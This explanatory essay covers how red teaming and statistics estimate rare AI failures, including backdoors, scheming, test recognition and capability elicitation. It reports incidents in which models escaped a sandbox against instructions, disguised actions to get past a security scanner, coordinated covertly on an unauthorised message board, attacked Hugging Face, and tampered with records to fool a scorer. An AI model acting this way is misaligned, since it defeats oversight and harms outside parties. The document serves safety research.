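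A good guess about the cause of the refund error can greatly reduce the testing needed to find it. Suppose the error happens only when two customers with the same name write at the same moment, which occurs in one of every five million tasks, and the assistant gets half of these cases wrong. A team that suspects this cause can stage the coincidence ten times and have a 99.9% chance of seeing the error. Without that guess, the team would need to run 30 million ordinary tasks for a 95% chance.

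A developer who wants to cite an unsuccessful red-team campaign as evidence that a model lacks a flaw has to know how often the campaign would succeed against a model that has it. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a model known to have the flaw, and notes that almost no laboratory reports it. As with error seeding, the measured rate can be too high if the flaw is easier to find in the practice model than in the model being tested.

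### Srivastava's bounds

Srivastava asks how well a tester can estimate a system's risk in use without knowing which inputs cause failures. To put numbers on the example of the self-driving car in snow, suppose that one car is safe and another fails whenever it snows, and that one test trip in ten million is snowy, compared with one in five trips in use. In 100,000 test trips, there is a 99% chance of no snow, in which case neither car fails and a tester who has only the test records must give both the same estimate. In use, the safe car never fails and the other fails on 20% of trips. An estimate of 10% is therefore off by 10 percentage points for both cars, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

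Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of inputs in use that contain it, and m the number of tests. Let L be how much more harm the model does on trigger inputs than on others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a passive tester, who draws test inputs at random, Srivastava proves that the average error for at least one of the two models must be at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

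For the cars, this guarantees an error of about 5 percentage points. A slightly more careful proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which gives the 10 points in the example. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by testing in snow on purpose, so the bound matters most for conditions that nobody has thought of.

An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava scatters the triggers so thoroughly that no pattern leads to them. A hash function, which turns each input into a number that looks random, gives every input a number between 0 and 1. The model misbehaves when the number is below ε. Whatever new input the tester chooses next, its chance of being a trigger is ε, so m tests have at most an mε chance of finding one. The tester's average error in the worst case is then at least

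(εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

This bound is much weaker than the passive bound because it contains ε in place of δ. With ε at one in ten million, 100,000 tests and L equal to 1, it guarantees an error of only about 1 in 40 million. Srivastava explains that scattering the triggers this way makes them, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The adaptive result therefore can't describe a fault like the snow, which is rare in tests and common on the road. To get that combination against an adaptive tester, Srivastava uses cryptography and supposes that whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a secret key, much like the firm that sold the bank its loan model.

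Kaur's and Srivastava's papers are single-author preprints, so the steps in their arguments are worth checking. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and the figures above follow from the formulas. But the figures rely on assumed harm rates, because developers publish few real ones.

Srivastava's passive bound also holds, but the proof of the adaptive bound omits the condition that the system must receive far more different inputs in use than the tester can try. Most chatbots meet this condition. If customers only ever sent ten different messages, though, a tester could try all ten and know the risk exactly, whatever the hash function did. An extension to models whose behaviour changes only partly when the trigger appears also contains a slip. The stated assumption is that the change is at least a certain size, but the proof assumes it is at most that size.

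### Forecasting from prompts that almost work

All of these calculations count each test only as a pass or a fail, which loses information. A language model usually picks its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, so a prompt that gets a refusal once might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They can calculate it for one specific harmful sentence in a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its words, even if the sentence would never turn up in a million samples.

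The researchers then measure how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the best 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the best 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should elicit a harmful answer about 1 time in 460, and the best in 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 prompts without seeing any harmful answers.

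To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it, then extend the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The straight line corresponds to one of the three, the Gumbel distribution.

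The main test covered two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the scores.

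The probability of one exact sentence only approximates the risk, since a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to forecast how often the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Here too, the method could often predict the behaviour's frequency when none of the prompts in the sample had produced it.

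The forecasting experiments by Jones and colleagues are the best reason to think that rare failures are measurable. They extended forecasts by a factor of up to 1,000. If the same pattern held at a larger scale, a developer could use 100,000 tests to forecast failures across 100 million uses. Jones and colleagues expect that it would, but could not afford to check. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

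### Estimating the chance of an output without waiting for it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure failures too rare to sample. They fed random strings of tokens to small language models with one to four layers and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

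One method is importance sampling, in which the tester makes the rare output more common and then corrects the measured failure rate. Suppose a tester changes the mix of inputs so that those causing the wrong refund are 100,000 times as common as usual. If 50 of 5,000 tests now fail, the failure rate is 1% in the altered mix, and dividing by 100,000 gives one in ten million in the original mix. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of millions of tests. In practice, different inputs become more common by different amounts, so the tester corrects for each one separately. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used this way if the tester can calculate those corrections.

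The other kind of method extrapolates from the model's activations. Wu and Hilton split the final activations from each run into two parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion artificial ones, which may include the rare output even if none of the real runs did. The method gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently.

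Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the same models and found serious problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

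Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-ten-million event might consist of seven steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with activations typical of the chosen inputs, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes new variations of them and repeats. Its estimates were often more accurate than those of the older activation method. But when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate.

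Nobody has shown that these methods work on a large model with realistic prompts. Parulekar and Liu tested models with at most four layers and a failure that consisted of a single token. Their method can also reach activations that no real text would produce. They present its estimates as diagnostic evidence and say explicitly that they are not a safety certificate.

### A sharp condition leaves no tail

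All three lines of work depend on some sign of the failure in ordinary inputs, and a failure with an all-or-nothing trigger may leave none. Suppose the assistant leaks records every time a message contains a certain string, which happens in one of every 50,000 messages, and that part of the string has no effect. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of not containing the string. In that case, the ten highest elicitation probabilities are the same as they would be in an assistant without the fault.

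If those ten follow the earlier pattern, the worst message in 100,000 is forecast to cause a leak about 1 time in 60. But the assistant will probably receive about two messages containing the string, and both will cause a leak. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because messages containing the string do not follow the pattern it describes.

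Importance sampling fails here for a different reason. If the search never produces the string, there is nothing to reweight, and the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton recognise that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as finding the failure, so they remain interested in methods that use activations. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is infeasible, but anyone who knows how the function works can estimate, without seeing an example, that a random input has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

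Whether a hidden rule leaves a tail depends on how the model learned it. A backdoor that sometimes responds to part of its trigger leaves a tail, which a forecast might detect if enough messages in the sample contain such parts. Backdoors trained to ignore near misses and signature backdoors leave no tail.

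## Long tasks, many agents and later events that a test cannot recreate

A refund error that occurs once in ten million tasks will turn up eventually if a team can afford enough tests. Extra tests do not help if every test leaves out the condition that causes the failure. Let c be the chance that a single test includes the condition, and r the chance that the system fails when the condition is present. The chance that a single test shows the failure is

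q = c × r.

If c is zero, q is zero too, even for a system that fails every time the condition arises.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the official American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing engine software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test, which kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit, but cut the controls back in ordinary driving.

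Ordinary driving, which the official test never included, caused the failure. An inspector could have repeated that test on every car Volkswagen sold, and every car would have passed.

In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

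A different laboratory test could also reveal the problem. After Volkswagen recalled the cars and claimed to have fixed them, California's Air Resources Board ran one phase of the official test repeatedly without a break, and emissions rose as the run went on. Repeating the official test in the usual way would have shown low emissions every time.

In Srivastava's self-driving car example, one test trip in ten million was snowy, so a manufacturer that ran enough tests would eventually have tested in snow. If no test trip is ever snowy, Srivastava's bound for a passive tester guarantees the same error of about 5 percentage points whether the manufacturer runs a hundred test trips or a hundred billion.

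Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to behave differently in the laboratory. An AI system can have the same kind of fault without anyone intending it, if its behaviour depends on something in real use that the tests leave out.

### Work that lasts longer than the test

Suppose the company gives its customer-service assistant a backlog of disputed refunds that takes three weeks to clear. The assistant keeps notes as it works, and by the third week the notes are so long that it loses track of an early instruction never to refund more than $500 without approval. Even a thousand one-day tests would miss this failure, because each would end before the notes grew that long.

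METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction when it measures how long a task AI models can handle. Its idea of a long task is something like repairing a complicated program, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

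METR contracts skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. By May, the best models had reached the upper end of the range these tasks cover, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

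The 16 hours are a person's working time. AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with tools) usually finish several times faster when they succeed, so even the longest tasks may involve only a few hours of continuous work by the agent. METR also designs the tasks to be self-contained, with results that a program can score, whereas most jobs draw on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project.

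When GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, repeatedly attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If harmful behaviour follows a similar pattern, a red team will learn more from trying a new kind of task than from repeating an old one many times.

In November 2026, METR published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations,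 none of which METR's staff judged useful. Scoring that kind of work takes expert judgement, so repeating it thousands of times is expensive.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working month about seven months later. Tests would have to lengthen just as quickly to cover the work that customers could then hand over.

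METR measures what models can do, and a model that can do month-long work won't necessarily misbehave in the third week. To find out whether it does, a red team has to run jobs that last that long. A short test has no chance of detecting misbehavior that starts in the third week, but a longer test would have some chance, and only time and money prevent a red team from running one.

### OpenAI's long-running model

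In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during this use the model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and later restored access for a limited group.

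The most detailed example comes from an internal evaluation, so a test did reveal that failure. The model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

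A half-hour test would have shown the model staying inside the sandbox. More half-hour tests would have shown the same, unless the model happened to find the weakness sooner in one of them.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. It openly said it was doing this in its written reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI does not specify whether this happened in a test or in ordinary work. It argues that each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time would miss where the steps were leading.

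OpenAI also found a plausible reason why long sessions differ from short ones. Its models were worse at remembering instructions late in a long run, much like the assistant that forgets the $500 limit, and a short test gives them little opportunity to forget. Training the models to remember better kept them within the rules for longer.

The developer's account is good evidence that tests missed failures that appeared in use. It does not show how common such failures are, because the developer chose the examples and did not report how many sessions went wrong.

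### Failures that need other agents

In July 2026, a test unintentionally exposed a failure that depended on many agents at once. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated from the rest. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

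The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began using the store as a message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and over the next five days the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

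Together the agents did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, however long it ran. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but would give the group useful information. For example, an agent with little budget left might break its own target program so that the others could learn how the system responded.

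The attack grew out of this effort. The agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked and to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. One agent found login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July, nearly all the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined quickly.

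In the formula, r was high and the test's designers had tried to make c zero. If the isolation had worked, OpenAI would have run tens of thousands of single-agent tests and seen no attack of this kind. But the 90% figure applies only to agents that had found the board, and many of these had been looking for ways to cheat, so a random sample might have been less willing to join.

The attack also needed an outside company's working systems and the login details to access them, which a typical test environment would lack. A red team could build a mock company with fake login details, but it would first have to think of this chain of events. It would also have to let the agents communicate and run for several days.

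Wijk and colleagues cite an OpenAI presentation reporting that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. A test designed around that behaviour might have revealed the risk before the attack on a real company.

The evidence for the scale of the incident is strong. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and could trace well over 95% of them to agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents' reasons are less certain. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

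### News from after the training data

A language model may behave differently when it sees evidence that the cutoff date of its training data has passed. Price, Panickssery and colleagues tested this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). They first showed that a simple classifier using a model's activations could tell past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy. They then trained models with a backdoor that was activated by news headlines from after the training period.

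Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour worked well against these backdoors but poorly against simpler trigger phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger of the models tested. All the models were small by later standards, so the result is weak evidence about how easily developers could remove such a backdoor from a current system.

A red team can trigger a backdoor that responds to any recent news by showing the model last week's headlines, because developers normally finish collecting training data months before they release a model. A backdoor that responds to a stated date, such as the phrase "the year is 2027" in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, is even easier to trigger.

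It is much harder to test how a model would respond to a particular event that has not happened yet. Suppose a model would behave badly only after a certain company went bankrupt. The red team could write a false news report of the bankruptcy, but it would first have to guess which company mattered. The report would also have to convince the model, and it is hard to write such fakes without leaving telltale signs. Redwood Research adds that a model asked to write the fakes for its own test may leave signs that it can later recognise, so the testers may have to use a different and perhaps weaker model.

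If the failure depends on something that only the event itself can supply, such as the factors of RSA-2048, the team cannot trigger it with a false report and has to wait for the event.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use, much as Volkswagen's software could tell when a car was being tested on rollers. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

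The models in that study answered a direct question about whether they were looking at a test. A model that can answer correctly may still never consider the question during ordinary work, or may consider it without changing its behavior.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that their models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test of alignment. The models committed fewer covert rule violations when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. So at least some of the good behaviour in those tests depended on the models recognising that they were being tested.

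Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of a red team's tasks, the team will observe violations in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%, of them. In use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate will be 5%. The team would still discover the problem but would underestimate its rate by nearly two-thirds. The team would have no chance of discovering it only if the model recognised every test and always behaved well in them.

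Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. The ExploitGym agents knew that a program would score them, and some had read the paper describing the benchmark. They tampered with their own records because they expected the scorer to check for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in such tampering. In the cases they saw, the agents always said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person.

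### Why a clean result is weak evidence against scheming

Some researchers worry about scheming, in which a badly misaligned model deliberately works against its developer's safety measures. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on behavioural red teaming, thinks such testing could give strong evidence that a model is scheming, but doubts it could give very strong evidence that a model isn't.

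An obvious escape attempt is much stronger evidence that a model is scheming than the absence of one is that it isn't. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming. Suppose also that red teams would catch an obvious escape attempt in 30% of scheming models and would see something that looks just as bad in 0.1% of other models. Seeing such an attempt multiplies the odds of scheming by 300 and raises the probability from 20% to about 99%. Seeing none multiplies the odds by about 0.7, because most scheming models would also have shown nothing, and lowers the probability to about 15%.

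Shlegeris says that to rely on a clean result, a developer would need a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and no more than 10% of the others. A model that isn't scheming would then pass 90% of the time and a scheming one 5% of the time, so a pass would be 18 times as likely from a model that isn't scheming. Shlegeris rounds this ratio, called a Bayes factor, to 20. He thinks red teaming might achieve a factor of 2, but that even 10 would be very hard to reach.

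| Bayes factor of a clean result | Probability of scheming afterwards, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 1.4% |

The factor of 9 comes from a method that is right 90% of the time, like the campaign in Kaur's illustration, and even that falls short of what Shlegeris asks for.

For the factor to reach 18, a scheming model must have no more than a 5% chance of passing, counting every way it might pass. Suppose the developer thinks a scheming model has a 10% chance of recognizing artificial situations, a 10% chance of misbehaving too rarely for the team to notice, and a 5% chance of acting harmfully in ways too subtle for the judge to detect. If these don't overlap, its chance of passing is 25%, and the factor is at most 0.9 / 0.25, or 3.6. Models that aren't scheming also make strange mistakes, such as writing code with an obvious security hole. If only half of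 them passed, the factor would fall to 0.5 / 0.25, or 2.

Searching harder for failures may not help. Shlegeris expects that an aggressive automated search, particularly one that uses the model's weights, would find inputs that make almost any model behave badly. Bad behaviour would then be poor evidence of scheming unless it was coherent and directed at a goal, for instance if the model revealed secrets that the developer could confirm independently. A search optimised to find coherent bad behaviour might even produce it in a model that had no such goal.

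Training a model on artificial examples can also weaken the evidence, because a scheming model might learn to be careful whenever a situation looks artificial. Adversarial training had a similar effect on some of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, which looked safe but kept their backdoors. Shlegeris adds that developers have an incentive to train on artificial examples because it makes a favourable result more likely, and that outsiders would find it hard to check how a developer interpreted ambiguous results.

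The factor of 2 is Shlegeris's judgement, not a measurement. He assumes a few years of steady progress in testing methods and no breakthrough. He also allows that the first scheming models might be careless and easy to trick, in which case a clean result would be stronger evidence.

The ExploitGym agents fit the optimistic half of his argument, since they planned their cheating in plain words and left a huge record of it. But they were trying to pass a benchmark, and Wijk and colleagues did not find a hidden long-term aim, so we can't infer much from the agents' openness about how a model with such an aim would behave in a test.

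### Making tests more like use

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed in its long-running model into new tests, to bring its testing closer to real work. It reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in production. Most tests lack this kind of evidence connecting scores before release with behaviour afterwards. Williams and colleagues have a similar aim in their study, which simulates deployment before a model's release.

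OpenAI also recreated a small set of internal work sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again with a new monitor. The monitor reviews each session as a whole and can pause it for the user to inspect. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some belonging to other employees.

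A replay is much more likely than an invented test to include the relevant condition, because the condition has already occurred once. It still may not reproduce the failure. OpenAI notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A replay also covers only failures that somebody noticed the first time.

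Staged release can reveal failures that nobody has seen before. Suppose an assistant mishandles one in every 200 jobs that last more than a week. If 100 employees each give it six such jobs before customers get access, there is a 95% chance that at least one goes wrong. Staged release includes the week-long jobs in real conditions that earlier tests lacked, so extra trials again raise the chance of finding a failure.

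This works only if somebody recognises the failure in time to limit the damage. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had posted on GitHub, but several other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. If a model leaked customer records, stopping it after the first case would not help the customers whose records were already exposed.

Shlegeris also proposes red teaming AI monitors, models that watch other models for signs of trouble, throughout deployment, because testers can then use real situations instead of inventing them. He still recommends against depending on behavioural red teaming alone. For a rushed but reasonable developer, he would put three times as much effort into other measures that limit what a scheming model could do as into red teaming.

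A small release also leaves out conditions that depend on scale. A trial in which 100 employees each use one assistant will not show what happens when 10,000 agents share a software store. The company would have to increase the number of agents in steps, watch how they interact at each step, and repeat its tests as the news changes.

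## Capabilities that appear after the tests are over

Suppose the red teams finish in March, and in May the company connects its customer-service assistant to the payment system. The assistant can now issue refunds, including to the wrong people. The red teams could not have found this flaw in March because the assistant had no access to payments then.

Basic capture–recapture assumes a closed population, meaning that nothing joins or leaves during the searches. Ecologists can come close to this by netting the same lake twice in one week. Their estimate then covers the fish in the lake that week and excludes any that hatch the next spring.

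### Flaws that arrive between searches

In the earlier example, the assistant had 100 reachable flaws. The first team found 40 and the second found 50, with 20 on both lists. Suppose an update between the two searches adds 40 flaws. The second team still finds half of all the flaws, which is now 70. The overlap stays at 20, so the estimate is 40 × 70 / 20, or 140, which is the correct total at the time of the second search.

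If the update also removes half of the old flaws, the second team finds 45, only 10 of which are on the first list. The estimate is then 40 × 45 / 10, or 180, although the assistant had 100 flaws at the first search and 90 at the second. The formula treats the removed flaws as flaws the second team missed.

In the 1960s, the statisticians George Jolly and George Seber developed a model for open populations, in which members come and go. Suppose two teams search before an update and list 70 distinct flaws between them, out of an estimated 100. The update adds 40 flaws and removes none. A third team then finds 70 flaws, 35 of which were already on the list. Since it found half of the known flaws, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the new total at about 140. That is 40 more than the earlier estimate, so the update added about 40 flaws.

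If old flaws may also have disappeared, the analyst has to estimate how many of the known ones still exist. With the Jolly–Seber model, the analyst does this by counting flaws that one team found, the next team missed and a later team found again. This requires searches both before and after the period being studied. With four searches, the analyst can estimate how many flaws appeared between the second and third, but not between the first two or the last two.

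The model cannot estimate arrivals after the final search. It also counts only arrivals that somebody has a chance of finding, so if the update added backdoors with long random triggers, the estimate would still be 40.

Another difficulty is more particular to AI. If the third team uses a better search method, it may find old flaws that the first two teams could not have found. The model would count these flaws as new because it cannot distinguish a new flaw from an old one that has only now become findable.

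### Absent, or present but not elicited

That distinction matters to a developer, because a better test could have found a capability that was already there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition, under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

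This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might still elicit it. It also excludes abilities that fine-tuning or tools might add. Six kinds of change after testing can give a system new abilities, and they differ in how much of the new ability was already there for testers to find.

| Change after the tests | Was the capability there at the time? | What the testers would have needed |
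|---|---|---|
| Better prompting | Yes | The better prompt |
| More computation per task | Usually | A larger budget |
| Longer memory | Usually | Software that keeps the model's earlier work |
| New tools and scaffolds | Partly, since the model may have the skill but not the access | The tool, or a realistic copy |
| Further fine-tuning | Sometimes | Good examples, or the later training data |
| Combination with other systems | Often not | The other systems, connected in the same way |

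Prompting is the clearest case, because the right prompt would already have worked during the test. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A tester who said this in every prompt would have underrated those models.

### One model, two scores

The best recent measurements of the effect of memory come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark's scaffold, called a harness, shows the model the game's state and carries out the model's moves. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

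In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official test harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

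OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but the benchmark's organisers also found a gap of similar importance when they tested OpenAI's next flagship model on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved the model's reasoning and summarised long conversations. Both results came out on the same day in September 2026, so they do not show a model improving over time.

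| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The table also shows that raising the computation per task from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score with the standard harness. With the other harness, there was almost nothing left to gain. More reasoning did not always help, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the standard harness, the low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000, so a team that chose low effort to save money would have paid more and seen much less of what the model could do.

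The model's weights were the same in both columns, so the capability was present and the standard harness failed to elicit it. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging what a model might do when people use it.

Another way to use computation is to try many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, five attempts give a 23% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%, so a tester with five attempts per task and an attacker with fifty would form very different opinions of it. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to open a locked account and hard when it is to design a new material.

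### Tools, scaffolds and other systems

A tool may give a model a new ability or let it apply one it already had. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a sandbox where it could run its own code. In one maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. It could presumably have written such programs without the sandbox, but it could not have run them. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together.

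Scaffolds often come from people outside the company that trained the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, identifies the "refinement loop" as its main theme. For each task, a program has the model propose a solution, checks it, feeds the result back and repeats. Some entrants built such loops around commercial models. A developer could have tested a loop like this before release if it had thought of one, but not every loop its customers would later invent.

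In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed five types of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. They compared them by estimating how much more computation in the original training would have raised the score by the same amount. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

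These figures are converted from published results, not measured in new experiments, and researchers tend to publish the techniques that work. Two fivefold gains may also overlap, so they may not combine into a twenty-five-fold gain. Still, the low cost of the techniques supports the survey's warning that many different people could improve a model after its developer has finished with it.

Combining systems can create abilities that no single system has, as it probably did among the ExploitGym agents. A red team can test such a combination if all the parts exist, but if one of them is a model that another company will release next year, there is no combined capability to test yet.

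### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden capability or teach a new one, and the two look alike from the outside. To avoid this ambiguity, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not, then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Because they knew the models had the ability, they could attribute any failure to recover it to the elicitation method.

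The models had about 7 billion weights, and the main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little.

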